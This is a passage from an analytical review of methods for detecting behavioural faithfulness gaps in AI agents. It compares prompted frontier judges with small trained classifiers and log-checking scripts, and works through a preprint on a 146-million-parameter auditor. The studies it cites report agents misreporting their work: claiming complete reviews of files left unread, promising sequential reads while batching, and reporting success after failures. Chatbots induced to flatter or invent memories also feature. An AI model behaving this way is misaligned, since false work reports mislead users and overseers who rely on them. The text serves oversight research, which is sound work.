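# Large judges or small purpose-built instruments: which better measures behavioural faithfulness in language models

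## What behavioural faithfulness is and how it is measured

Behavioural faithfulness is the match between what a language model says or implies about its own conduct and what it does. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to do things such as open files, run commands and change databases. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to open fifty files one at a time, without scripts. The agent replies that it will read each file individually, then makes a single batch call that summarises all fifty. Anyone who sees only the reply will believe that the agent followed the instruction, but the tool-call log, the system's record of the agent's actions, shows that it didn't.

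Such mismatches are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. The agent left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap.

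Developers who hand over a task and come back for the report need an automatic way to catch this, and researchers disagree about what works best. One option is a judge, a large general-purpose language model prompted to classify or score another model's output. The other is a purpose-built instrument, made for one measuring task and usually far smaller. The dispute sharpened in July 2026, when Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) reported in *A small language model detects behavioural faithfulness gaps* that a model with 146 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had beaten a frontier judge. They later withdrew that general claim.

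### What the definition takes in and leaves out

The definition doesn't depend on the agent's intent or on whether it completes the task. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim whenever the agent's own transcript contradicts it, regardless of whether the model was deceiving anyone or had lost track. An agent can fail at a task and report the failure accurately, or do a lot of real work and misreport it. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its branch to the wrong repository and reported "Done".

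The word "implies" brings in promises and self-descriptions. *Position* (2026) frames the test for self-descriptions as a question about two texts, namely whether the trait the model declared describes the behaviour in its later response. Often it doesn't, so asking a model how it behaves is a poor way to measure its behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models read a description of a situation and stated how they would behave in it, and their answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual behaviour. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models had more information about the test items, but other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a given model's behaviour better, at 0.35.

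Two other properties are also called faithfulness. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers reflects what drove the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer, and checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A tool-call log can't be used to check this, because whatever drove the answer happened inside the network. Faithfulness to a source, the sense used in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), is whether an answer sticks to the document that the user supplied.

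An agent can easily have some of these properties without the others. It could summarise a contract accurately, explain truthfully why it chose its wording, and still claim to have read an appendix it never opened. Even the full phrase "behavioural faithfulness" has more than one meaning. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses "behavioral faithfulness" for a set of consistency checks between the steps of a robot model's reasoning, which is closer to the chain-of-thought sense.

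### The instruments, from small to large

Pattern matching is the smallest instrument. It takes in text and returns a match or no match. Young's detector, for example, consists of 38 search patterns for wordings such as "the professor suggested". It costs nothing to run but misses any wording that its author did not foresee. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used two sets of patterns to sort the closing messages of failed customer-service agents into false claims of success and honest admissions of failure. The patterns matched human labels in 91.5% of 200 cases, while GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched them in 83.5%. The 200 cases excluded the fifth of messages that the patterns could not sort, which somewhat inflates the patterns' score.

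A log-checking script reads the tool-call log, sometimes along with the agent's own account, and returns a count or a score. The system in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) intercepts each tool call and records it where the agent cannot edit the record. A separate program compares the calls with the steps the agent reported and returns a fidelity score from 0 to 1. Invented and hidden actions both lower the score. This catches an agent that reports a search in the Montreal region when its call went to Ashburn. But a script can't interpret a free-form report. Smyth and colleagues use a script to establish which files reached the agent, then pass the result to a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which decides what the report claimed.

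A read-out, or probe, takes a model's internal activity as input. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave a small model a piece of reasoning together with a question about its quality. They condensed each layer's numbers into one list, for instance by averaging over the tokens, and fitted a simple classifier that turns the list into a quality score. They trained only the classifier, not the language model, typically on fewer than 100 examples per score level. Their labels came from a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, so this read-out was trained to imitate a large judge. A read-out is tiny, but it needs a model to read from, which can be any size.

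Small trained classifiers take only the text as input and return a probability. Advani's simplest one turns a transcript into weighted counts of words and word pairs and fits a logistic regression to them. The largest is a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model with 184 million parameters that processes 512 tokens at a time.

Mid-sized judges are general models of roughly 7 to 27 billion parameters that developers have trained further to evaluate or filter text. They read an exchange and return a label from a fixed list. Llama Guard 3 returns "safe" or "unsafe", and ShieldGemma returns "yes" or "no". Prometheus 2 is more flexible because it accepts user-written criteria. However, in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) got unexpected results from it with every prompt except its developers' template.

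A prompted frontier judge can be given anything that fits in its input, such as a rubric, the reply, the log and worked examples, and it returns whatever the researcher asks for in the prompt. In Bloom, an evaluation tool from the AI company Anthropic, a researcher describes a behaviour and the judge scores each transcript out of 10 for its presence, with a threshold of 7. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra an agent's report and the record of the work behind it, and the model returned a verdict on each claim with its evidence and reasons.

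### Scoring an instrument

Researchers score an instrument against ground truth, a reference label that may come from logs, people, the construction of the test or another model. In a hypothetical example, 20 of 100 agent reports contain a false claim about the agent's own work, and a small classifier and a prompted judge each check all 100 for such claims.

| | Small classifier | Prompted judge |
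|---|---|---|
| False reports flagged, out of 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Honest reports flagged, out of 80 | 12 | 4 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of false reports that the instrument flags. Specificity is the share of honest reports that it does not flag. The classifier catches more false reports than the judge but also raises more false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which is 16 of 28 for the classifier and 12 of 16 for the judge. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Here it is 0.67 for both instruments, although they behave quite differently. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for false reports and the F1 score for honest ones.

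Plain agreement with the ground truth is a bad guide when one class is rare. An instrument that flagged nothing at all would agree on 80 reports out of 100. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The classifier agrees with the ground truth on 84 reports. It flags 28% of them, and 20% are actually false, so chance would produce agreement of 0.28 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.80 = 0.632. Its kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.632) / (1 − 0.632), or 0.57, compared with 0 for the instrument that flags nothing.

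AUROC applies to instruments that return a score. It is the chance that a random false report scores above a random honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means the instrument tends to score honest reports above false ones. If two false reports score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the false report scores higher in three of the four pairs of one false and one honest report, so the AUROC is 0.75.

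Yes/no verdicts produce many ties. Each tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so the AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.825 for the classifier in the table and 0.775 for the judge. Either AUROC would probably have been higher if the instrument had returned a graded score, because a score also orders the cases within each verdict. Comparing one instrument's scores with another's verdicts therefore puts the second instrument at a disadvantage.

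McNemar's test checks whether two instruments that sorted the same cases differ in their error rates by more than chance would explain. The classifier was wrong on 16 reports and the judge on 12. If both were wrong on the same 5, the classifier alone was wrong on 11 and the judge alone on 7. The test ignores the cases where both were right or both were wrong, and computes (11 − 7)² / (11 + 7) = 0.89. The usual threshold for significance is 3.84, so we can't conclude from these 100 reports that either instrument makes fewer errors. A thousand reports with the same proportions would give 8.9, which is above the threshold.

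### Size and supervision

In this literature, small models have usually been trained on labelled examples, while large models are usually prompted without examples, which is called zero-shot prompting. Prompting with a few worked examples is called few-shot. When a trained classifier beats a zero-shot judge, the result could be due entirely to the classifier's training rather than its size. This applies to the comparison between the 146-million-parameter auditor, which was trained, and the frontier judge, which was prompted zero-shot.

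Some studies hold either size or method constant. Li and colleagues compared a trained read-out with a prompt on the same small models, and the read-out did far better. Since size was constant, the difference came from training and from where in the model the judgement is read. *JudgeProfile* (2026) instead varied size among 21 prompted judges, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The two smallest picked the second of two responses about 80% of the time, even after the researchers swapped the order, so prompted models do seem to need a minimum size. Above that minimum, size is less closely related to performance. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested 16 prompted judges of up to 14 billion parameters and concluded that reliable evaluation doesn't require a large proprietary model, though no single small one was best everywhere. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared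 54 judges and found that architecture and training mattered more than parameter count.

Studies usually don't test a large model given the same labelled examples as the small one. Yang and colleagues partly fill this gap. They built a taxonomy of false claims by hand-coding 339 real ones and included it in their prompt for GPT-6 Astra, so the judge benefited from labelled data without being trained on it. Its macro-F1 was 93.1%, against 80.4% for the same model with a one-line question, so "zero-shot" performance evidently varies widely with the prompt.

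### The case for small instruments

Repairing a database takes broad competence, but distinguishing a true account of the repair from a false one may take much less. Li and colleagues propose that accurate evaluation needs significantly less capacity than generation, which they call the Semantic Capacity Asymmetry Hypothesis. If they are right, making an evaluator larger soon stops helping, and the quality of the labels determines how accurate it is.

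Advani's experiments are the best evidence for this. On customer-service tasks that were not in the classifiers' training data, the word-count regression reached an AUROC of 0.85 and DeBERTa (184 million parameters) reached 0.83. Five judges under five different prompts never exceeded 0.65, and supplying the full task specification didn't help. Advani attributes the failure to confident closing language, which is common in false claims of success and which the judges treated as a sign that the work was done. A classifier trained on actual outcomes can learn to discount such language or treat it as a warning sign.

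One of Advani's word-count classifiers takes about a millisecond per transcript and a judge takes about four seconds, so the classifier can screen everything an agent does. If human reviewers have time for one transcript in ten, the classifier's selection includes 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. Half of the transcripts it flags are false alarms, which is tolerable for triage but not for automatic enforcement. The judges tested, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the current frontier, so the size of the gap may be out of date even if the mechanism behind it still holds.

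### The case for large judges

Advocates of large judges point out that the failures are varied and look ordinary. Yang and colleagues needed eleven subtypes to describe their 339 claims. In 69% of the claims, the agent had overstated its success, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll" when the page fetched more items through a "Load more" button. The report's wording is normal, so detecting the error requires knowing what infinite scrolling is and comparing the claim with the code, which a word count cannot do. GPT-6 Astra, given the taxonomy, caught the error. However, Yang and colleagues did not run a small classifier on the same claims, so their result shows that a large judge can do this work but not how badly a trained small one would fail.

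On this view, the ability to recognise a behaviour is part of general understanding and improves with it. Biskupski and Kleber tested 37 prompted models on eight sets of human-labelled answers, and only one model with 8 billion parameters or fewer passed their first check of correctness. They also considered most specialised models too limited to serve as general-purpose judges. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) similarly cites earlier work which found that fine-tuned judges do well in particular settings but do not replace stronger general evaluators.

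A judge can also measure a new behaviour as soon as someone has described it. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a prompted judge applied a rubric for undesirable chatbot behaviour and agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.76 among the raters themselves. A trained instrument needs labelled examples first. When Advani trained classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, the best of them fell to an AUROC of about 0.69 and needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain to recover to around 0.8.

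## A 146-million-parameter auditor compared with a frontier judge

Shin, Kang and colleagues have published three versions of the preprint that compares their 146-million-parameter auditor with a frontier judge. In version 2 they argued that one measures faithfulness "not by scale but by a small, purpose-built instrument". In version 3 they wrote that neither "small wins" nor "large wins" is a well-formed claim until someone names the target, meaning the property that the labels mark. The scores behind the earlier conclusion had barely changed, but Shin and colleagues had also scored the same replies against a second set of labels, on which the judge scored higher than the auditor.

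### How the auditor works

The first version was a much broader manuscript about AI companions. Shin and colleagues proposed a companion made of three small systems that would run on the user's device, one to ask creative questions, one to manage memory and one, the auditor, to check honesty. The auditor had to be small because private conversations were not supposed to leave the device. Shin and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that a small auditor would be enough, because detecting dishonesty is a problem of geometry rather than cognition and so scale is not the variable that matters.

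The auditor is a 16-layer transformer, the standard design for language models. Shin and colleagues trained it from scratch in 14 hours on one graphics processor, for about $26. Each of its 812,833 training examples contains a model's statement, a "behavioural trace" and a label for whether the two are consistent. They obtained the trace by neutralising any cue about what the user wanted to hear, then asking the model 6 to 12 follow-up questions about how it had reached its answer. The trace records which features the model weighed, how it ranked the alternatives and why it rejected some of them. Suppose a user hints that they prefer one laptop, and the model recommends it "for its battery life". If the model ranks a different laptop first without the hint, the recommendation and the trace conflict.

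Three trained raters labelled each example and agreed well (kappa = 0.84). But a trace of this kind is a second statement by the same model, not a record of what it did. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models often describe their own behaviour wrongly, so the auditor learned to predict whether two accounts from one model would match, which isn't quite the same as whether an account matches what the model did.

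In use, the auditor sees only the utterance. It represents the utterance as a point in a 128-dimensional space, predicts where the trace would lie in the same space, and converts the distance between the two points into an estimated probability of a mismatch:

g = σ(w · d + b)

Here d is the distance, w and b are two fitted numbers, and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. The space is hyperbolic, so its volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which suits data with a tree-like structure. Shin and colleagues expected honest pairs to occupy a narrow region of this space and fabricated ones to scatter, because there are many more ways to make up a plausible account than to give a true one.

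The auditor has fourteen "heads", small output layers that each answer one question. Shin and colleagues divided the 90,314 held-out items among them. The best-known result is from the "faithful" head, which was right on 90.7% of its 25,064 items. Other heads did much worse. The confidence head was right 58.1% of the time, and the "compliance" head was right on 64.4% of its 491 items. All of these items came from the same collection process as the training data, so the 90.7% shows how well the auditor does on familiar material, not whether it would recognise a new kind of misbehaviour in a new setting.

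### The test on 720 replies

Shin and colleagues built a second test around three traits that could harm the user of a companion chatbot: sycophancy, fostering dependence, and confabulated memories, where the chatbot claims to remember shared experiences that never took place. Each item had a persona, a question designed to bring out the trait, and a six-turn memory of earlier conversation. The model writing the replies, called the generator, answered each item twice, once under a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) meant to induce the trait and once under a neutral prompt that kept the companion role but demanded honesty. Three generators, two from the GPT family and one from the Claude family, each produced 120 pairs of replies, for a total of 720 replies.

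Only some of this concerns behavioural faithfulness. Claiming a false memory clearly does, because the companion misstates its own record. A sycophantic reply does if it presents flattery as an honest opinion. Fostering dependence is harmful mostly for other reasons, and a companion could do it without saying anything untrue about itself.

For this test, Shin and colleagues used a logistic regression instead of the auditor's fourteen heads. They froze the model, averaged its internal activations over the words of each reply, and fitted the regression to the averages. In each round they fitted it on the 480 replies from two generators and tested it on the 240 from the third. The rotation matters because a classifier can easily learn one model's verbal habits, which are useless on a generator it wasn't fitted on.

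The judge read the same replies with a rubric for the relevant trait but no worked examples, and returned a yes/no verdict. The first version describes it only as a zero-shot frontier judge. It was probably an OpenAI model, since Shin and colleagues call the Claude replies the ones furthest from the judge's distribution.

### Exposure and manifestation

Replies in this test can be labelled for exposure, meaning that the generator wrote the reply under a prompt meant to induce the trait, or for manifestation, meaning that the trait appears in the reply. The labels can differ because models do not always follow harmful prompts. A companion chatbot instructed to foster dependence might still advise a lonely user to phone a friend, and that reply is positive for exposure and negative for manifestation. A separate automatic judge found the trait in 61.4% of the replies written under trait prompts,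 or about 221 of 360. The labels therefore disagree on at least 139 replies, nearly a fifth of the whole set.

The earlier claim that the small instrument had won was based only on exposure. In version 3, Shin and colleagues scored both instruments on exposure and manifestation, and varied the output format (a verdict or a continuous score). The table gives each instrument's AUROC on exposure, then on manifestation, with the change in brackets.

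| Output format | Auditor | Judge | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from the auditor, verdicts from the judge | 0.804 → 0.690 (−0.114) | 0.718 → 0.811 (+0.093) | 0.207 |
| Scores from both | 0.804 → 0.690 (−0.114) | 0.834 → 0.958 (+0.124) | 0.237 |
| Verdicts from both | (−0.076) | 0.718 → 0.811 (+0.093) | 0.169 |

The −0.076 in the last row follows from the judge's change and the interaction.

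The interaction is how much the gap between the instruments changes when the target changes. In the first row, the auditor leads by 0.086 on exposure and trails by 0.121 on manifestation, so the interaction is 0.207. The confidence interval excludes zero in all three rows.

Manifestation matches behavioural faithfulness more closely, because the definition of faithfulness concerns what a model said and did on a particular occasion. A model that resists a bad prompt has done nothing unfaithful. The judge outperforms the auditor on manifestation regardless of output format.

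Measuring exposure is still useful. A regulator or an app store might want to know whether a company has given its chatbot manipulative instructions, even if most replies look harmless. They could average the scores across many replies from one chatbot, so a weak signal in each reply might be enough. Version 2 was wrong to present success on this task as success at measuring faithfulness.

### Why the reversal disappears and the interaction doesn't

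When both instruments return scores, the judge leads on both targets, by 0.030 on exposure and 0.268 on manifestation. The change of format raised the judge's figures by 0.116 on exposure, enough to erase the auditor's earlier lead of 0.086, and by 0.147 on manifestation. The interaction remains because these gains were similar, which left the difference between the two gaps almost unchanged.

A simple model shows how much the output format alone can matter. Suppose the auditor's scores for exposed and neutral replies follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.804 then puts the centres of the curves 1.21 standard deviations apart. If we split the scores at the best threshold and keep only the verdicts, the AUROC drops to about 0.73. Discarding the auditor's confidence therefore removes most of its lead over the judge's 0.718.

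Shin and colleagues equalised the format in two ways, only one of which changed the format alone. They turned the auditor's scores into verdicts by applying a threshold, which alters nothing else. To obtain scores from the judge, they also asked it a new question specific to each target, so its gain of 0.116 on exposure could come partly from being asked the right question. With a rubric for sycophancy, the judge is directed to look for sycophancy, not to guess what instructions the chatbot had received. The thresholded comparison is therefore the better evidence that format alone can remove the reversal, while the comparison of scores better shows what each instrument can do when researchers use it properly.

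### What a perfect reader could score

Even a flawless judge would barely beat the auditor's 0.804 on exposure with verdicts. This conclusion does not appear in the preprint.

An instrument that returns binary verdicts has an AUROC equal to the average of its sensitivity and specificity. If it flags a share s of the positives and a share f of the negatives, its AUROC is (1 + s − f) / 2.

A perfect detector of the trait would flag every reply that shows it and no others, so it would score 1 on manifestation. On exposure, if no reply written under a neutral prompt shows the trait, it would flag 61.4% of the positives and none of the negatives, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.614) / 2, or about 0.81. The other 38.6% of exposed replies would count as misses because they do not show the trait. If some neutral replies do show it, the score would be slightly lower. The auditor's 0.804 is therefore about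 what a perfect detector would get on this target, and a judge's verdicts could not score much higher however well it recognised the traits.

The same reasoning applies to an imperfect reader. Suppose that it flags a share s of the replies that show the trait and a share f of those that don't, regardless of the prompt behind them. If p is the share of exposed replies that show the trait, the reader flags ps + (1 − p)f of the exposed replies and f of the neutral ones. Putting these into the formula gives:

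exposure AUROC − 0.5 = p × (manifestation AUROC − 0.5)

So the reader's advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to the share of exposed replies in which anything happened. The judge's verdicts scored 0.811 on manifestation, which predicts a score of 0.5 + 0.614 × 0.311, or 0.69, on exposure. They scored 0.718, slightly above the prediction, so the judge's weak result on exposure isn't evidence that it reads badly.

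The auditor does not fit this pattern. With 0.690 on manifestation, a reader of content should score about 0.62 on exposure, but the auditor scored 0.804. It must be detecting some effect of the trait prompts in replies that never show the trait. The judge's continuous scores also reflect some of this, since its exposure score of 0.834 is above the 0.81 limit. To reach that score, even a judge that ranked every reply showing a trait above every neutral one would have to rank the other exposed replies above neutral ones at least 57% of the time.

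It isn't clear what the extra signal is. It may be faint versions of the trait, too weak for the labelling judge to count. It may also come from the neutral prompt, which required honesty and may have filled the neutral replies with caveats that the trait prompts did not encourage. Shin and colleagues argue that the paired design rules out detection by style because both replies in a pair share a generator and a context, but the prompts differ, and that can change a reply's style as well as its substance.

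This also makes the size of the interaction look less surprising. A perfect detector of prompts would score 1 on exposure and about 0.86 on manifestation, because it would flag the 139 exposed replies with no manifestation. A perfect detector of content would score 0.81 on exposure and 1 on manifestation. The interaction between the two would be about 0.33. Shin and colleagues measured 0.207 with two imperfect instruments, and any pair in which one leaned towards detecting prompts and the other towards detecting content would produce a similar interaction.

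### The Claude Haiku replies

In version 2, Shin and colleagues gave a further argument for the auditor. On one generator's replies, the judge "falls to chance", with an AUROC of 0.52, while the auditor still scores 0.66. They took this as a sign that a judge is less reliable on text unlike its own, and that the small auditor generalises better.

Claude Haiku, the generator in question, mostly did not follow the trait prompts, and only about 15 of its 120 exposed replies show the trait. This limits the score that even a perfect reader of content could get. By a second calculation that is not in the preprint, such a reader would flag 12.5% of the exposed replies and none of the neutral ones, for an AUROC of (1 + 0.125) / 2, or about 0.56. A reader with the judge's average skill at recognising the traits would get 0.54, and the judge actually got 0.52.

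| | Claude Haiku | The two GPT-family generators |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed replies that show the trait | about 15 of 120 | about 206 of 240 |
| Exposure AUROC of a perfect yes/no reader | 0.56 | 0.93 on average |
| Judge | 0.52 | 0.82 and 0.83 |
| Auditor | 0.66 | 0.84 and 0.91 |

The "fall to chance" thus mostly reflects a drop in the number of replies that contained anything to find. The judge may have done a little worse on Haiku's text than elsewhere. Its AUROC of 0.52 means it flagged about five more exposed replies than neutral ones, where a perfect judge would have flagged fifteen more. But a shortfall of ten replies is too small to support a theory about which texts judges can read.

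The auditor scored 0.66 on Haiku, well above what a perfect reader of content could achieve, so it was responding to something in replies that the labelling judge considered clean. This would help an inspector looking for a hidden prompt, but it would give a false alarm to a user whose companion had just behaved well.

More than half of the auditor's total lead over the judge on exposure comes from Haiku, the generator that behaved best. The lead is 0.14 on Haiku and averages about 0.05 on the two GPT-family generators.

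### What the small model contributed

The controls in the preprint make it harder to credit the result to the auditor's design or original training. Shin and colleagues tried all fourteen pre-trained heads on the 720 replies, and every one scored below 0.5. The heads that had done well on held-out data tended to rate neutral replies as more suspect than replies written under trait prompts. The score of 0.804 came from a new read-out fitted to 480 labelled replies from this test. Someone who ran the downloaded auditor unmodified on a companion chatbot would get nothing useful.

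Advani met a milder form of this difficulty when moving classifiers from airline conversations to retail ones. Shin and colleagues suggest that the auditor's internal representation carries a signal that transfers, even though its heads do not. The read-out's results on unseen generators are consistent with that, but they don't establish that the signal came from the 812,833 examples of honest and dishonest utterances. Most language models represent tone, caution and warmth in some form, and a read-out from an ordinary small model, or even a regression on word counts, might do as well with the same 480 replies.

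When Shin and colleagues unfroze the auditor's last layer and trained it along with the "honest" head for four passes over replies from two generators, the average AUROC on the third generator fell from 0.804 to 0.729. A layer has millions of adjustable weights, whereas the read-out has at most a few hundred, so training the layer on so little data probably let the auditor memorise quirks of the two generators.

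The hyperbolic geometry didn't help either. Even in the first version, where it was the central idea, Shin and colleagues didn't claim that curvature helped with this task, and in version 3 they state that it gives no advantage here. Another experiment in the first version suggests that curvature helps with hierarchies, and deciding whether a reply came from a trait prompt is a yes/no question with no hierarchy. They trained the same small add-on to a language model with the curvature on and with it almost off. On a task with a hierarchy of categories, the curved version ended with a loss (a measure of error) of 0.10, against 0.23 to 0.34 for the nearly flat one. On grade-school mathematics there was no real difference, at 0.118 and 0.112.

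This removes the original explanation for why a small model should be able to do the job. If honesty detection depended on having the right geometry, the geometry should affect how well a model detects dishonesty. The remaining explanation is the more ordinary one that a small classifier can learn a distinction from labelled examples.

### Using both instruments

The auditor responds partly to traces of the prompt and the judge mostly to visible behaviour, so they should make different mistakes. They almost certainly do on Haiku's replies, where the auditor separates exposed from neutral replies better than any reader of content could. Using both can therefore be more useful than using either alone.

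One simple rule flags a reply if either instrument flags it, and another flags it only if both do. Consider a hypothetical set of 100 exposed and 100 neutral replies, where the aim is to detect exposure. The auditor correctly flags 73 exposed replies and wrongly flags 27 neutral ones, as the bell-curve model above implies. The judge correctly flags 50 and wrongly flags 6, a split chosen to match its AUROC of about 0.72. The example also assumes that their mistakes are independent.

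| | Exposed replies caught | Neutral replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor alone | 73 | 27 |
| Judge alone | 50 | 6 |
| Either flags | 86 or 87 | 31 |
| Both flag | 36 or 37 | 1 or 2 |

The "either" rule suits triage. The "both" rule suits automatic enforcement and can also save money, because if the auditor runs first, the judge only has to read the replies that the auditor flagged, which is half of them in this example. The assumption of independence is optimistic, because both instruments are likely to misjudge an unusually subtle reply, and shared mistakes reduce the benefits of combining them.

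The choice also depends on the target. If we want to measure manifestation, many of the auditor's extra flags fall on replies that show no trait, and these become false alarms under the "either" rule. The judge's scores already reach 0.958 on that target, so the auditor can add little except speed and low cost.

Some outside evidence supports mixing instruments. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety lab, found that averaging the scores of different judge models consistently beats running a single model several times, and that averaging the scores of two cheap models often beats one run of an expensive one. It also found that models have different systematic biases, with some judging more severely than others, which is why running the same model again corrects so little. All of those instruments were prompted judges, however. A trained read-out differs more from a judge than two judges differ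 from each other, so combining the two could help more, but Apollo Research's result doesn't establish that.

### How far to trust the comparison

The largest weakness is that the manifestation labels come from a single language model acting as a judge. The auditor wins on the exposure labels, which are certain because Shin and colleagues know which prompt they used. The judge under test has a larger win, but on the manifestation labels, which people could dispute, and it is itself a language model reading the same text. If both models mistake ordinary warmth for fostering dependence, the judge under test will score higher for repeating the error and the auditor will score lower for avoiding it. Some of the judge's 0.958 may be agreement of this kind. The labels are unlikely to be worthless, since judges can track human opinion fairly well on similar material, as the kappa of 0.71 in *EUDAIMONIA*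 suggests. Human ratings of even a hundred or two of the replies would show how much the reliance on one model's labels matters.

The difference in supervision also matters, because the preprint includes no judge trained on the same labels as the read-out. With a fair question and a continuous score, the zero-shot judge still did slightly better than the read-out on exposure, which is impressive given that it had no training on the task.

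The comparison also covers only three generators, and the auditor's AUROC on exposure ranges from 0.66 to 0.91 across them, a spread wider than the interaction itself. Resampling these 720 replies would give a confidence interval for how the result might vary with other replies from the same models. It would reveal little about a fourth model, and one well-behaved generator, such as Haiku, can move the average considerably. In the version 3 reporting standard, Shin and colleagues ask researchers who publish an AUROC to state the target, the evaluator and its output format. The standard should also include the share of exposed replies that show the behaviour. An exposure score can't be interpreted without it, because that share limits how well any instrument that reads content can score.

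The traits in this test came from explicit instructions, but the first version of the paper motivates the test with the worry that an assistant could gradually acquire harmful traits as it accumulates memories of one user. A companion that drifted into flattery over months would have no trait prompt, so the traces that help the auditor on exposure might not exist. Shin and colleagues also note that the auditor has not been shown to detect four kinds of dishonesty, including strategic deception and a model understating its own abilities.

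The authors declared no competing interests in the first version but disclosed patent applications in version 3. If those applications cover the auditor, the authors stood to gain from the claim that a small instrument beats a frontier judge. They withdrew that claim anyway because of their own additional measurements, which is a reason to take the later version more seriously than the earlier ones. The first version also compares models and human raters on 32 agent sessions. The labels for that comparison come from logs, so it avoids the problem of one model grading another.

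## What text alone can reveal, tested against tool-call logs

An agent that summarised fifty files with one batch call could have written the same report as an agent that opened them one at a time. A judge of any size that has only the report must guess which agent wrote it, while a short program can count the calls in the tool-call log. Shin's *The Compliance Gap* makes the most ambitious case that access to the right record matters more than the size of the judge, using a benchmark, a theorem and a study of human raters. The evidence supports a more modest claim, that text usually carries some information about what an agent did but often not enough to determine it.

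### Promises and actions

Shin's main metric is the difference between two rates:

compliance gap = verbal compliance rate − actual compliance rate

The verbal rate is the share of sessions in which the agent claims in its text to follow the user's procedure. The actual rate is the share in which the log shows that the agent followed it. An agent that always claims to follow the procedure and never does has a gap of 100 percentage points between the two rates.

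The gap between how often an agent promises and how often it complies is calculated over a whole set of sessions, so opposite mismatches cancel out. Suppose that in 100 sessions an agent breaks a promise 30 times and complies without promising another 30 times. The gap is zero, although the agent misled users in 30 sessions. Catching individual false statements requires comparing the agent's words with its actions in each session.

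Scripts count the actions recorded in the logs, but even with a perfect log, someone has to decide what to count. For file reading, one script divides the number of files the agent opened individually by the total number of files. Another divides the number of batch calls by the total number of tool calls. These ratios can give very different impressions of the same session. If an agent opens 25 files one by one and handles the other 25 in a single batch call, it has followed the procedure for 50% of the files, but only 1 of its 26 calls, or 4%, was a batch call.

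Shin tested six models on five kinds of task:

| Task | What the log has to show | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential reading | A separate read call for each file | 0% |
| Interleaved reporting | Findings reported on each file before the next one | 63% |
| Cross-reference | Three sources read individually and compared before a verdict | 20% |
| Privacy first | A scan for personal data, then masking, then analysis | 4% |
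| Audit trail | A recorded reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes the pattern to how developers train these models. People compare written replies and choose the better one, so a model learns to give detailed reasons but is not rewarded for steps that leave no trace in the reply. The table fits this explanation, but the tasks also differ in other ways. In the audit-trail task, the required behaviour is itself a kind of writing, so the model's words and actions are less likely to differ.

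In the best-known result, on sequential reading, the six models complied in 0 of 60 sessions under the default wording. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and followed it in none. However, Shin gives the default wording as "check these files", which doesn't specify a method, so reading the files in a batch is a reasonable response. Unless another part of the prompt supplied the procedure, the models had nothing to agree to, and the verbal compliance rate of at least 90% that Shin reports for these sessions is hard to interpret.

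The sessions in which the user explicitly banned batch reading are a better test of whether agents break instructions. Average compliance in those sessions was about 65%. Four of the six models scored 90% or more, while GPT-4o stayed at 0% and Llama 3.3 at 10%. Compliance was also very sensitive to wording. Mentioning a deadline raised it to about 75%, even though a deadline gives agents little reason to work more slowly. In another experiment, Shin sent a single correcting message in 30 of the default sessions, and it fixed the behaviour in all of them. The 0 of 60 is therefore evidence about what these models did by default, and they are all well behind the current frontier.

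### What the theorem proves

Shin's second theorem is about detection. Let Y be the agent's text and B its behaviour, for instance 1 if it complied and 0 if it didn't. The best prediction of B from the text is E[B | Y], the average behaviour among sessions with that text. The residual is whatever this prediction misses:

D = B − E[B | Y]

The theorem is that I(D; f(Y)) = 0 for any reader f that sees only the text, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Shin concludes that no human or model, now or in the future, can detect the compliance gap from text alone.

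That conclusion is too strong. The residual is the part of behaviour that a reader can't predict after using everything relevant in the text, so it's nearly true by definition that the text can't help predict it. The theorem puts no limit on how good the prediction E[B | Y] can be, so it holds whether the text reveals almost everything about behaviour or nothing.

In a hypothetical set of 100 sessions, the agent complies in 50. A phrase such as "I opened each file in turn" appears in 90% of the compliant sessions and 60% of the others.

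| | Complied | Did not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase present | 45 | 30 |
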